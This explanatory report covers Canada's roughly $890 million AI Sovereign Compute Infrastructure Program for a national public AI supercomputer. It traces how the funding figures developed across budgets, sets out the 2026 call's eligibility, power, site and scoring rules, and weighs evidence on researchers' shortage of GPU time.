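# Canada's AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program

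## What Canada is building and where the money comes from

The AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) is a Canadian federal program to build a national public supercomputer for artificial intelligence. On 15 April 2026, the government opened a competition for an organisation to design, build, operate and maintain the machine, offering the winner about $890 million over seven fiscal years (all sums are in Canadian dollars). University researchers and companies doing research and development would use it. In *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), the government promised a Canadian-owned system among the most advanced of its kind, and expected it to help with work in health care, energy, advanced manufacturing and basic science.

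"Sovereign" means, broadly, that the machine would be in Canada and that Canadian institutions would control it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge, has split the work into two parts. The Infrastructure Build Layer covers the hardware, the data centre and the staff who run both. The National Service Layer covers user support, training, data services and the link to the systems Canadian researchers already use to get computing time. On its program page, *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, ISED ties the $890 million only to the Build Layer, and the April 2026 call invited applications only for that layer.

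### Compute, GPUs and supercomputers

ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* defines compute as the computational resources that AI systems need for tasks such as processing data, running algorithms and training models. Ways to measure it include counting chips and counting chip-hours. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. Data-centre developers more often measure the electrical power a site can draw, in megawatts, because power limits how many chips a building can hold.

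Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, a job that breaks up into a great many small sums that a chip can do at once. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, each good at working through varied instructions in sequence. A GPU has thousands of simpler ones that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, consist largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers, and those break up in the same way. (The word GPU here also covers other chips that do the same job, such as Google's TPUs.)

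Developers train a large model by spreading it and its data over hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Each GPU computes a small correction to the model, and the GPUs combine their results before the next step begins. A training run can have hundreds of thousands of these steps, so slow links between the GPUs leave expensive hardware idle.

A supercomputer is designed for jobs of this kind. It has thousands of processors that can work on one problem together because they share storage and a very fast internal network. Researchers usually have to apply for time on a public supercomputer. If a committee or agency approves the request, scheduling software starts the job once enough processors are free. Researchers typically pay little or nothing. Commercial cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms, own data centres and rent out machines by the hour or on longer contracts,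 for anything from hosting a shop's website to training a model. Their customers don't need a committee's approval, but the bill grows with every hour of use.

Hardware no longer clearly distinguishes supercomputers from commercial clouds. Cloud companies now rent out GPU clusters with supercomputer-class networks, and Microsoft's Eagle system, part of its Azure cloud, ranked third on the TOP500 list in November 2023. The remaining differences are who owns the system, who decides which work gets time on it, and who pays for it.

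The TOP500, published every June and November, ranks the most powerful supercomputers among those whose operators submit a result. Each result comes from one test, High Performance Linpack, which times the machine as it solves a very large system of linear equations. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives a score in operations per second. The fastest machines score above 10¹⁸, or one exaflop.

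The TOP500 ranking is only a rough guide to AI performance. Its benchmark, Linpack, requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and a chip designed for AI can be many times faster at this lower precision than at 64 bits. The companies with the largest AI clusters also mostly stay off the list. A Canadian machine could rank high and still be much smaller than the private clusters that train the leading models. The government did not set a target rank in its announcement of the call.

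### From Budget 2024 to the April 2026 call

The funding began with a $2.4 billion package of AI measures that Justin Trudeau's government announced on 7 April 2024, shortly before that year's federal budget (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Of this, $2 billion was for building computing capacity and giving researchers, start-ups and growing firms access to it. Two-thirds of the package was scheduled for the last two of five years. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the budget left $1.6 billion of the spending on compute and on AI development and adoption to 2027–28 and 2028–29.

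ISED consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations from research, industry and civil society in the summer of 2024. The department reports that they said compute was expensive and little of it was available in Canada. They also said that the shortage needed immediate attention and that new infrastructure takes years to build.

The answer to the consultation was the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (the Compute Strategy), which the industry minister of the time, François-Philippe Champagne, launched on 5 December 2024. In Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), the $2 billion appears in three parts:

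- Up to $700 million to draw private investment into Canadian AI data centres, through a competition named the AI Compute Challenge. Companies, consortia and academic-industry partnerships could apply, and priority would go to Canadian projects that could show a high return on the public's money and sound environmental performance.
- Up to $1 billion for public supercomputing.
- Up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing time that Canadian companies buy. BetaKit's *Federal government outlines $2 billion in AI compute spending commitment* described it as help with near-term needs while longer-term domestic capacity went up.

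SCIP belongs to the second part, but the same billion also has to pay for a smaller secure computing facility. Shared Services Canada (the government's internal IT agency) and the National Research Council will lead that facility, which will also serve national-security research. Up to $200 million more would go to expanding existing public machines, including those of the country's AI institutes and of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (the Alliance), the federally funded non-profit that coordinates computing for researchers. This expansion was the quick relief that people had asked for in the consultation, and the supercomputer was always expected to take longer.

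In February 2025 ISED invited statements of interest in SCIP to learn who might build such a machine, and how, before asking for full applications. The invitation closed later in 2025, and no call for applications followed that year. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) introduced the access fund, which Champagne presented as a way for small and medium-sized firms to compete on more equal terms with larger ones.

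By then Canada had a new prime minister, Mark Carney, and a minister for AI, Evan Solomon. In November, Carney's first budget, the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025), proposed $925.6 million over five years for "large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure". According to the public register of briefing notes, Solomon's office received a note for decision titled *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program Materials* (2026) on 31 March 2026. The call opened fifteen days later, about fourteen months after the invitation for statements of interest and two years after the money first appeared in a budget.

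| Date | Source of the figure | Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Budget 2024, whole AI package | $2.4 billion | Five years | Compute, plus start-ups, AI adoption, safety and support for workers |
| April 2024 | Budget 2024, compute only | $2 billion | 2024–25 to 2028–29 | The Compute Strategy, including the access fund |
| December 2024 | Compute Strategy, public part | Up to $1 billion of the $2 billion | Within the same five years | The supercomputer, a secure facility and upgrades to existing machines |
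| November 2025 | Budget 2025 | $925.6 million | 2025–26 to 2029–30 | Public AI infrastructure: $800 million from earlier provisions, $125.6 million new |
| April 2026 | SCIP call | About $890 million | 2026–27 to 2032–33 | The Infrastructure Build Layer only |

The starting year is one year later in each successive document. Canada's federal fiscal year runs from April to March, so the seven years of the SCIP call end in March 2033, four years after the last year of the original plan.

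### What the $2.4 billion refers to

The government launched the Compute Strategy with $2 billion. Reports on SCIP often give the figure as about $2.4 billion, which is the size of the whole AI package in Budget 2024. ISED's summary of that package lists the $2 billion for compute alongside $200 million for the regional development agencies, federal bodies that would use it to help AI start-ups bring products to market and to speed up adoption. The remaining $200 million or so went to other aims, including wider use of AI, safety and help for workers who have to change jobs.

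Norton Rose Fulbright's *ISED's consultation on AI compute*, a law firm's briefing from the consultation period, correctly describes the strategy as one part of a $2.4 billion package. The entry *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) in the OECD's database of national AI policies also correctly puts the commitment at $2 billion over five years. Shadow AI Watch, a website that covers AI governance, mistakenly gives the strategy a total of about $2.4 billion, although the amounts it lists ($700 million, up to $1 billion and $300 million) add up to $2 billion.

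### Why the supercomputer has three budgets

Successive figures for the supercomputer's cost are $705 million, $925.6 million and $890 million. They cover largely the same money, so adding any two together counts some of it twice.

The oldest and lowest figure dates from the day of the launch, when *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer* (Hemmadi, 2024) gave only the order of magnitude. ISED's early descriptions of SCIP allocated up to $705 million of the $1 billion in public money to the supercomputer. Subtracting that and the $200 million for existing machines leaves about $95 million for the secure facility, assuming that ISED meant the three items to use up the whole billion. The department's current outline of the strategy gives no separate figure for SCIP.

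Budget 2025 raised the total, but most of the $925.6 million it announced was not new. The government said that $800 million would come from funds "previously provisioned in the fiscal framework", meaning money already in its spending plans. The new money was therefore $125.6 million, a little under 14 per cent. The origin of the $800 million is less clear. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, and *The Future is Now*, from the research organisation Signal49, trace it to Budget 2024. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, traces it to the Fall Economic Statement of December 2024. These accounts could both be right if the autumn statement carried forward money from the spring budget. The amounts suggest that it did, since the $1 billion for public computing, less the $200 million for existing machines, is exactly $800 million. However, this is an inference, because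 the budget's announcement gives only the total.

The Dais also calculated, correctly, that almost 90 per cent of the direct AI funding in Budget 2025 was not new. AI spending totals $950.6 million, including $25 million that Statistics Canada was to find within existing resources for a program to measure AI use. Of that total, $825 million, or 87 per cent, came from money already in the plans.

The Budget 2025 money is part of SCIP, which the government described in April 2026 as the product of investments from both Budget 2024 and Budget 2025. Some have read it as a second large commitment. In the Senate, a senator described $2 billion in Budget 2024 "followed by another $1 billion in Budget 2025" and asked how the two would fit together. The government's representative, Pierre Moreau, replied with the $925 million figure. The law firm Bennett Jones, in its review of the year, called the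 sum "additional" and compared its purpose with that of SCIP, as though the two were separate. If the $800 million did come out of the original envelope, Budget 2025 raised the federal commitment to AI compute from $2 billion to about $2.13 billion, well short of $3 billion.

Budget 2025 mentions a "Sovereign Canadian Cloud" just before the $925.6 million, which adds to the confusion. Signal49 treats the money as funding for that cloud, but the budget assigns it to public AI infrastructure and to access for "public and private research". That fits a research supercomputer much better than a service for hosting government or hospital data.

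The budget's $925.6 million and the call's $890 million cover different work and different years. The budget's five years end in March 2030, and the call's seven end in March 2033. The $35.6 million difference therefore does not show whether funding was cut, or how much the National Service Layer or the rest of the program will receive. Some of it may pay for user services or ISED's own administration. Spread evenly, the call provides about $127 million a year, compared with $185 million a year in the budget. Actual payments will be uneven because a builder has to buy most of the chips near the beginning.

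The government owes none of the $890 million until Parliament has voted the funds and ISED has signed a contribution agreement, the contract under which a federal department pays a recipient for agreed costs. *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported the sum as the amount on offer to the organisation that the government selects, and ISED's program page says that the program "will provide" roughly that much. However, ISED's *Program guide* for applicants says only that the program "may provide up to approximately $890 million".

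### Federal plans since the call opened

The Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) appeared within weeks of the call. *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), a note for possible bidders by the law firm Torys, discusses the two together because the update set out six pillars for a forthcoming national AI strategy. The government had promised in Budget 2025 to deliver that strategy by the end of 2025. On 3 June 2026, Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) reported that it was due the next day, and that a version they had obtained contained a $500 million fund to finance Canadian technology firms and hundreds of millions of dollars for AI adoption, commercialisation, compute and research. ISED published the strategy as *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "AI for All".

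The Government of Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. Its main promise on compute was financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity, as NetNewsLedger reported in *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology strategy* (2026). Three weeks later, the government added $700 million to the access fund, bringing it to $1 billion, according to Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026). The access fund is a separate part of the Compute Strategy, so the increase does not add to the supercomputer's budget. ISED still listed about $890 million for SCIP on the program page after applications closed on 1 June 2026.

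## What the April 2026 call requires

Bidders had from 15 April to 1 June 2026 to submit a full plan for the supercomputer, with evidence that they could get the chips, power the building and run the machine for years. ISED set out the rules in its program guide and took questions at webinars in May.

### Who may bid

The lead applicant must be a non-profit organisation or a post-secondary institution, incorporated in Canada. It may apply alone or lead a consortium that can include companies, research organisations and other levels of government. If the bid succeeds, the lead applicant signs the contribution agreement, so ISED asks it for proof of its legal status, three years of financial statements and details of its other federal funding. An organisation may lead only one bid but may join others as a partner.

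Companies cannot apply directly, though Torys advised them that universities and research institutions might want their expertise in a consortium. For-profit companies could respond in their own right to the 2025 invitation for statements of interest, according to *Canadian sovereign AI*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. ISED presents the narrower 2026 rule as a way to uphold its sovereignty requirements. That explains why the lead must be Canadian better than why it cannot be a business, since a Canadian-owned company could also keep control of the machine in Canada.

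A company that wanted to take part had to find an eligible lead on its own. In its *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*, ISED declined to introduce possible partners or name applicants, so most of what the public knows about the bids comes from the bidders.

The call will select one organisation or consortium to be responsible for designing, building and operating a single national system, according to ISED's webinar slides, *Overview of the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) and Application Process* (2026). Hemmadi reported that bidders may spread the hardware over several sites. However, the slower links between cities would make a single large training run harder.

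### How the two layers divide the work

The winner will provide only part of what users of the machine need. ISED's guide lists 43 services and assigns each to the Infrastructure Build Layer, the National Service Layer or both.

| Responsible layer | Number of services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Build Layer | 14 | Job scheduling, storage, firewalls, hardware maintenance, physical access to the data centre |
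| Both layers together | 9 | Identity and access management, cybersecurity, incident response, a national software repository |
| National Service Layer | 20 | Helpdesk, user accounts, allocation of computing time, workshops, data curation |

If a university biologist wanted to train a model on protein data, the service provider would open an account for her, process her request for computing time and help her adapt her code. Both organisations would manage her login and protect the system from intruders. The builder's software would schedule her job according to the time she was allocated, and the builder's technicians would replace any GPUs that failed.

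ISED wants a separate service layer to avoid a stand-alone facility with its own accounts and rules. The department will choose the service provider in a second selection, so bidders had to explain how they would work with an organisation that had not yet been named. ISED told them to leave the service layer's costs out of their budgets and to wait for updates through official channels. If the second selection runs late, the builder could have working GPUs before the full arrangements for allocating and supporting their use are in place.

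### What must be running after 18 months

ISED requires a viable plan for "significant service delivery", with a target date about 18 months after the parties sign the contribution agreement. Applicants set their own date for full capacity, and ISED says in the FAQ that they may reach the target through phased deployment. An applicant could, for instance, open the machine to users with a quarter of its GPUs and install the rest over the following two years.

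Under the guide, the winner must deliver the first significant service within 18 months of signing with the government. Hemmadi wrote that bidders must have the supercomputer operational within 18 months of signing, which sounds like a deadline for the whole machine. BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* correctly separates the first significant service from full operation, but counts the 18 months from the winner's selection, which comes before signing.

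ISED never defines "significant". One scoring category refers to a "minimum deployment threshold", but the guide contains no figure for it in GPUs, megawatts or users, and the FAQ contains no minimum or maximum project size. ISED explained in the webinar slides that it had set no precise number of GPUs because their cost fluctuates. Each bidder therefore proposed its own version of a significant service, and the contribution agreement is the natural place to turn the winner's proposal into a firm commitment.

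ISED expected to notify the winner in the fall of 2026, and by early November it had not named one on its program page. If the parties signed on 1 January 2027, the 18-month target would fall on 1 July 2028. The machine would then have four years and nine months of service before the funding period ends in March 2033.

### The evidence bidders had to supply

ISED encouraged bidders to fit as many advanced GPUs as they could into a system with adequate storage, networking, power and cooling, because the chips are the largest uncertainty in price and delivery. Bidders had to describe the whole architecture, predict its performance on standard tests and state how many GPUs it could eventually hold. They also had to describe at least three kinds of research job the machine would suit and some it would not. To earn marks for hardware availability, they needed supply agreements, purchase orders,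 guaranteed allocations from vendors or a validated list of parts.

A bidder whose design closely matched a supercomputer already in operation could attach that machine's documentation. Anyone proposing something new had to justify it and show that it would not slow the build. This favoured proven designs, which mostly rely on foreign chips. ISED also awarded marks for incorporating Canadian technologies and for acting as a testbed for them, so bidders had reason to propose a conventional main system with a smaller experimental section. The guide lists such a testbed among the builder's services.

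For the site, ISED asked for:

- the location, and the owner of the land and buildings, including any leases and third-party interests
- the person or body that ultimately controls the property, and any foreign interest in that controller
- every permit the project needs, and whether the bidder has obtained it
- engineering or architectural drawings and a detailed schedule of construction, installation and testing

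Lockwood notes in *Canadian sovereign AI* that bidders had to give much more detail about the site than about the computer, and that they had to describe the entire system in about 750 words. The guide largely supports this, with separate sections on power, cooling and physical security in addition to the one on the site. The emphasis is practical, because GPUs are of little use until a building can power and cool them.

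Bidders had to state their power supply in megawatts at four points: now, at the 18-month target, at full deployment and after any later expansion. They also had to attach evidence, which could be a power purchase agreement, an electricity supply contract, a letter from the utility confirming a connection or capacity, or a feasibility study from the utility. A supply contract commits the utility to deliver, whereas a feasibility study may show only that a connection is possible. The webinar slides are worded more strictly than the guide. They call for "committed" power and cooling capacity within about 18 months, while the guide allows evidence of "committed or planned" arrangements.

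The call required less documentation for cooling and water than for energy. Bidders had to attach proof of energy supply, but not of water supply. They had to estimate how many million litres the facility would draw and discharge each year, describe the cooling technology and explain how it could expand. Their risk assessment had to cover water availability at full operation. ISED set no limit on water use. Where the project might affect Indigenous lands or waters, bidders had to explain any plans to assess and reduce the harm.

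ISED also scores applications on energy efficiency. It asks for the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a data centre whose computers draw 20 megawatts needs 24 megawatts from the grid, and most of the extra four typically goes to cooling. ISED set no maximum PUE, but assessors will prefer low figures that the building's design supports.

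Bidders also had to name the main roles in the project, attach a staffing plan for running the machine and describe their experience with large computing systems. They had to show how they would separate open academic work, companies' work and sensitive data such as health records, because all three may share the same hardware.

### What the money may pay for

Eligible costs include chips, networking, storage, electrical equipment, cooling, software, security and staff. Applicants had to break down their spending by category and fiscal year, and estimate what the equipment would still be worth when the funding ends. That estimate gives ISED a rough measure of how much useful hardware will remain.

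ISED usually limits "reasonable operational expenditures" to 15 per cent, but may allow up to 20 per cent. The guide does not specify what total the percentage applies to. If the total is the full $890 million, the usual limit is about $134 million and the higher limit is $178 million, or roughly $19 million and $25 million a year over seven years.

It is also unclear which costs count towards the limit. The guide's examples include administrative salaries, insurance, travel, rent and utilities. Utilities include electricity, one of the largest costs of running a supercomputer. But the same list of eligible costs has separate entries for operating compute infrastructure and operating facilities, and the budget instructions refer to an "indirect cost cap". The limit therefore most plausibly covers overheads but not the direct costs of running the machine. A bidder could not be sure of this,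 because ISED will settle the details in the contribution agreement. Depending on the answer, tens of millions of dollars could move between the hardware budget and the running costs.

The conditions on land and buildings are tighter. Applicants could include the cost of buying or leasing them, but had to show that the expense was necessary and reasonable and would help the machine start running on time. ISED also asked them to explain why they chose an undeveloped or existing site, and why they chose to rent or buy. The money still depends on further approval from Parliament and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending, so a bidder that needs a new building could win the competition and still have to find the money for it elsewhere. A university that already has a suitable building avoids most of this risk.

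Leased computing equipment is eligible if the applicant can show that the lease meets the sovereignty requirements, which require Canadian entities to own the core computing and storage infrastructure or control it by contract. The "Canadian-owned" system that the Government of Canada promised at the launch could therefore include hardware that Canadian entities control but do not own.

Anything a bidder spends before ISED confirms it as the winner is at its own risk. The department may consider earlier costs during negotiations but makes no guarantees. Yet bidders earn marks for purchase orders and guaranteed chip allocations, and a firm order can require a deposit. A wealthy institution, or one with a large company as a partner, can reserve hardware more easily than a small non-profit. Orders that take effect only if the bid wins would reduce the risk, provided the supplier agrees to hold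 the chips.

Hemmadi reported that applicants do not have to match the federal money with a set amount of their own. They are still expected to seek funds from provinces, municipalities and companies, and ISED awards marks for doing so. Applicants must list cash separately from in-kind contributions, such as staff time or the use of a building. They can also propose to charge companies for access and reinvest the revenue in the system.

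### Screening and scoring

ISED first checks that the applicant is an eligible organisation, that it has supplied proof of its status, and that the bid meets the sovereignty requirement. Officials can settle the first two from documents, but the third calls for judgement, because they have to decide whether Canadian control would last through the design, construction, operation and renewal of the machine. Torys noted that sovereignty is also assessed in the later scoring, so a bid can pass the screening and still lose marks on it.

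For bids that pass, technical execution (the applicant's capacity to deliver the machine) counts for 60 per cent of the score and alignment with ISED's five priorities for 40 per cent. Officials assess the bids with advice from Canadian and foreign experts, whom the department has not named in the guide.

The two parts of the 60/40 split overlap. ISED lists 21 categories under technical execution and repeats 13 of them, with the same descriptions, under the priorities.

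| Priority | Categories | Of which also under technical execution |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing compute capacity | 3 | 3 |
| Speed to delivery | 4 | 4 |
| Future scalability | 4 | 4 |
| Sovereignty and governance | 5 | 2 |
| Economic impact | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 13 |

The first three priorities consist entirely of technical categories. "Facility readiness", for example, is one of the 21 technical categories and one of the four that make up speed to delivery, so a bidder with a finished, powered building earns credit for it in both parts of the score. A strong plan for jobs, training or outside funding earns credit only once, within a priority that has ten other categories.

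ISED has not published the weights within either part, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. If all 21 technical categories carry equal weight, each of the five priorities is worth 8 points, and the categories within a priority count equally, then facility readiness is worth 60/21 + 8/4, or about 4.9 points out of 100. Under the same assumptions, complementary funding, one of the eleven economic categories, is worth 8/11, or about 0.7.

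Six of the shared categories depend heavily on the site: deployment plan, facility readiness, facility capacity, facility scalability, energy efficiency and cooling. Together they are worth about 29.8 points, while all eleven economic categories together are worth 8. Suppose two bids are otherwise equal, but one has a ready site and earns 90 per cent of the site points and 60 per cent of the economic points, while the other earns 60 per cent of the site points and 90 per cent of the economic points. The bid with the ready site would lead by 6.5 points, with 31.6 from these categories against 25.1.

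If all 27 entries under the priorities counted equally, the eleven economic ones would be worth 16.3 points and the first bid's lead would shrink to 2.9. For the two bids to tie, economic impact would need about 24 of the 40 priority points, with the other four priorities sharing the rest equally and the technical weights unchanged. ISED could have chosen such weights, but a department that lists speed and capacity among its priorities would have little reason to. The economic plan matters most when the leading bidders have equally good sites, because few other parts of their bids would then separate them.

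Much of what the assessment scores under the headings for national priorities is engineering. Those headings carry 40 per cent of the score, which is why Torys told prospective bidders that the assessment "favours alignment with national priorities." But of the 35 distinct categories in the two parts, only 14 belong to the priorities alone: the eleven economic ones, and three under sovereignty that cover the project's contribution to Canadian resilience, its governance and Indigenous participation.

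The guide also does not specify whether assessors mark a shared category once and use that mark in both parts, or mark it separately in each. It sets no minimum score for either part, so a bidder could not tell whether a very strong site would make up for a poor economic plan.

### The legal status of the call

Applying, or even winning, does not entitle a bidder to funding. ISED states in the guide that the call does not oblige the government to sign an agreement, make a payment or fund any proposal. Funding requires Treasury Board authority, a vote by Parliament and a signed contribution agreement.

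Parliament usually approves this kind of spending a year at a time. The President of the Treasury Board presents the government's spending plans, known as Estimates, then introduces bills to authorise the money. The Government of Canada's *2026–27 Estimates* describes an interim bill in March that covers the first three months of the fiscal year, followed by a second bill for the spending in those Estimates. A department cannot lawfully spend more than Parliament has authorised, so a seven-year project depends on a series of votes unless Parliament funds it through other legislation.

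Negotiations with the winner will also settle matters the guide leaves open, including the exact limit on operational spending and the treatment of costs incurred before the award. The winner, not the government, will buy the equipment. ISED reviews each bidder's purchasing plan during the assessment and may add conditions before the project starts.

The 18-month target period begins only when the parties sign, so long negotiations would not break the target, but they would use up part of the funding period, which has a fixed end.

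## The case for a public supercomputer

The government argues that Canada has strong AI researchers but too little computing power. "What we need now is access to large-scale computing power," Minister Solomon said when the government opened the call. The previous November, he said in Toronto that he had heard one message across the country: "We need compute. We need it to be Canadian." *Ottawa puts $42.5M into new AI infrastructure at University of Toronto* (McIntyre, 2025) reported the remark, along with researchers' complaints that the shortage limited the scale and speed of their work.

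The best argument for using public money is that most research earns nothing for the people who do it. A company can rent GPUs and recover the cost from its customers, but a university team that publishes its ocean simulations for anyone to use has no such income, and no commercial provider has a reason to serve it for free. *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada's most powerful supercomputers* (Scott, 2026) describes one group that simulates the entire ocean on Trillium, the University of Toronto's supercomputer, and another that models the insides of stars. Daniel Gruner, the chief technology officer of SciNet, which operates Trillium, told Scott that every field of science now needs compute.

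Many members of the government's AI strategy task force also wanted more computing capacity. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* found that this was one of the few requests common to their submissions, which otherwise contained varied and sometimes conflicting ideas.

Supporters of the public supercomputer argue that researchers cannot get enough computing time, that some leave Canada as a result, that sensitive data should be kept in Canada, and that Canadian technology firms could test their products on the system. The evidence is strongest for the shortage of computing time and weakest for researchers leaving because of it.

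### What researchers said in 2024

ISED's consultation in the summer of 2024 combined roundtables with a thirteen-question online survey. According to ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024), the survey drew 942 responses, 49 per cent of them from industry and 20 per cent from researchers or people at post-secondary institutions. Most of the rest came from interested members of the public, governments and non-profits.

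Canadian AI firms named cost as a barrier more often than respondents from the research community did, at 45 per cent compared with 25 per cent. Among the research respondents, 43 per cent named limited availability. About 40 per cent of them got free computing time from the Alliance. They described long waits at busy points in the academic year, and some participants said this could lead researchers to change their projects to fit the available hardware. The public machines often had only a few GPUs in each server, which made large AI jobs harder to run.

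The survey is better evidence of what people wanted than of how many wanted it. Respondents chose whether to take part and which questions to answer, and only 22 per cent completed the survey. They were asked how they would benefit from Canadian-owned infrastructure, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The roundtable hosts included Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto), whose researchers stand to gain from a new machine.

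The consultation also came before a large upgrade. ISED noted at the time that new equipment was coming but might still not be enough.

### The machines Canada has now

Most of that equipment arrived in 2025, in four new clusters: Fir at Simon Fraser University, Nibi at the University of Waterloo, Rorqual in Montréal and Trillium in Toronto. All four use Nvidia's H100, a GPU that came out in 2022 and now has faster successors.

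The Alliance measures GPU capacity in reference GPU units (RGUs), which give more weight to faster chips. Fir's capacity is 7,808 RGUs, as the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reported. The core count in the TOP500 entry for Fir implies about 640 H100s, so each H100 is worth 12.2 RGUs. The same calculation for Trillium gives the same ratio, with about 240 H100s. Applying it to the other machines shows how much GPU time researchers had to compete for in 2025:

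| Machine | Capacity in H100 equivalents | RGU-years requested | RGU-years granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 640 | 17,427 | 5,342 | 31% |
| Rorqual | 324 | 9,582 | 3,200 | 33% |
| Nibi | 288 | 7,245 | 2,573 | 36% |
| Trillium | 240 | 3,766 | 1,277 | 34% |
| Narval (older, Montréal) | 104 | 5,842 | 1,281 | 22% |
| Total | 1,596 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

The table leaves out three clusters that the AI institutes help run for AI researchers: Killarney (Vector), TamIA (Mila) and Vulcan (Amii). Their GPUs were not part of the competition.

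Fir cost $80 million, according to Education News Canada's *Canada's fastest academic supercomputer is now online at SFU after $80M upgrades* (2025). Scott said the chips and other hardware at Trillium's site were worth close to $200 million.

Trillium is also getting more GPUs. In November 2025 Solomon announced $42.5 million for the University of Toronto, with $40 million for equipment and $2.5 million for two years of operation and staffing. The university is adding $100,000. The federal money came through the Alliance, which had asked seven institutions for proposals to meet an "urgent need" for AI compute, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*. Timothy Chan, an associate vice-president at the university, expected the purchase to triple Trillium's GPU capacity by spring 2026, according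 to BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure*. That would give Trillium the equivalent of about 720 H100s, slightly more than Fir.

Canada's machines are modest by international standards and are slipping down the TOP500. Fir entered the list at 78th in June 2025, the rank Hemmadi gave in April 2026, but it had fallen to 87th by November 2025 and 105th by June 2026. It was about 111th in November 2026, based on the positions of machines with scores just above and below its own in OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), a Russian-language summary of that month's list. Trillium's GPU section was 197th in June 2026, based on its score from before its expansion, according to the TOP500.

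Canada had 16 systems on the November 2026 list, more than Britain's 13, but they accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the list's total performance. That was the smallest share in the G7, behind France at 1.6 per cent and Britain at 2.4 per cent. On this measure, Canada still trails every other G7 country in high-performance computing, as ISED said it did in 2024.

The TOP500 list is a poor measure of AI capacity, though. A Shared Services Canada machine outscored Trillium, 12.91 petaflops to 9.49, but its entry lists only general-purpose processors, not GPUs. The list also omits many commercial clusters, and the November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years as AI data centres absorbed new hardware, according to Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Canada's top entry a year earlier was a commercial Telus system in Rimouski, Quebec, which ranked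 78th, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Built Canada's Fastest AI Supercomputer, Benchmark Data Shows* (2025). Canada's total AI capacity is probably larger than its share of the list suggests, but university researchers cannot use the commercial part for free.

### How large the shortage is

Requests for GPU time are more direct evidence. In 2022, researchers received 24 per cent of what they asked for, after requests had more than tripled in five years, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 resource allocations competition results*. They received 21 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025, when they asked for 43,862 RGU-years and received 13,673. The Alliance has since run a 2026 round, listed in its *RAC Annual Reports*.

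Canada's academic computing shortage is mainly a shortage of GPUs. New clusters tripled GPU capacity between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, but requests rose by 83 per cent and most still went unmet. The Alliance awarded 70 per cent of this capacity, and awarding all of it would have met only 44 per cent of requests. Researchers without an award can still run jobs when the machines have room, usually after a longer wait. Capacity on ordinary processors also tripled, while requests for them rose by only 10 per cent, and the share of requests granted rose from 43 to 84 per cent.

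These figures overstate the need in one respect. The time is free, so researchers have little reason to request less than they might use. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that most applicants request more GPU time than they need and then underuse it, although it tries to limit this by checking each project's technical justification and past GPU use. The 69 per cent that was not granted therefore does not measure how much research failed to happen, or how much time researchers would have bought at market prices. Research can be worth more to the public than researchers could pay, but requests for free time do not measure that value either.

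The competition figures also understate demand in other ways. The competition is only for projects that need at least 25 RGU-years, or about two H100s for a year, and companies, which SCIP is also meant to serve, cannot enter. Researchers are also unlikely to request time for a job too large for any existing machine. Meta reported using 1.3 million GPU-hours on H100s to train the smallest model in its Llama 3 family, released in 2024 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). That training would occupy all of Fir for 85 days, or use 13 per cent of the GPU time the Alliance awarded nationally in 2025.

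Chan told BetaKit that the Toronto expansion would let academics train and validate models with billions of parameters, which "was not possible before in the Canadian academic ecosystem". Fir's hardware could already train such a model, but the practical limit was each project's share of the machine, because hundreds of other groups would have had to give up their time on it for weeks.

The Alliance values an RGU-year at $1,167, including equipment and operation, so meeting every unmet GPU request in 2025 would have cost about $35 million. The SCIP call offers an average of $127 million a year. Academic requests in 2025 would not by themselves justify a machine on that scale, so the case for one depends on demand from companies, much larger projects and growth. If requests kept rising by 83 per cent a year, by the 2028 round they would be six times as large as in 2025, and meeting them at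 the same cost per RGU-year would take more than $300 million a year. Growth that fast may not last, since some researchers probably asked for more in 2025 because they knew bigger machines were coming.

National research facilities, such as large shared laboratories, want guaranteed, commercial-level service and faster, more flexible allocations, according to the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI, 2026), which funds research equipment. CFI argues that the process for individual researchers does not suit these facilities. A larger machine would not solve this problem if the National Service Layer allocated its time in the same way.

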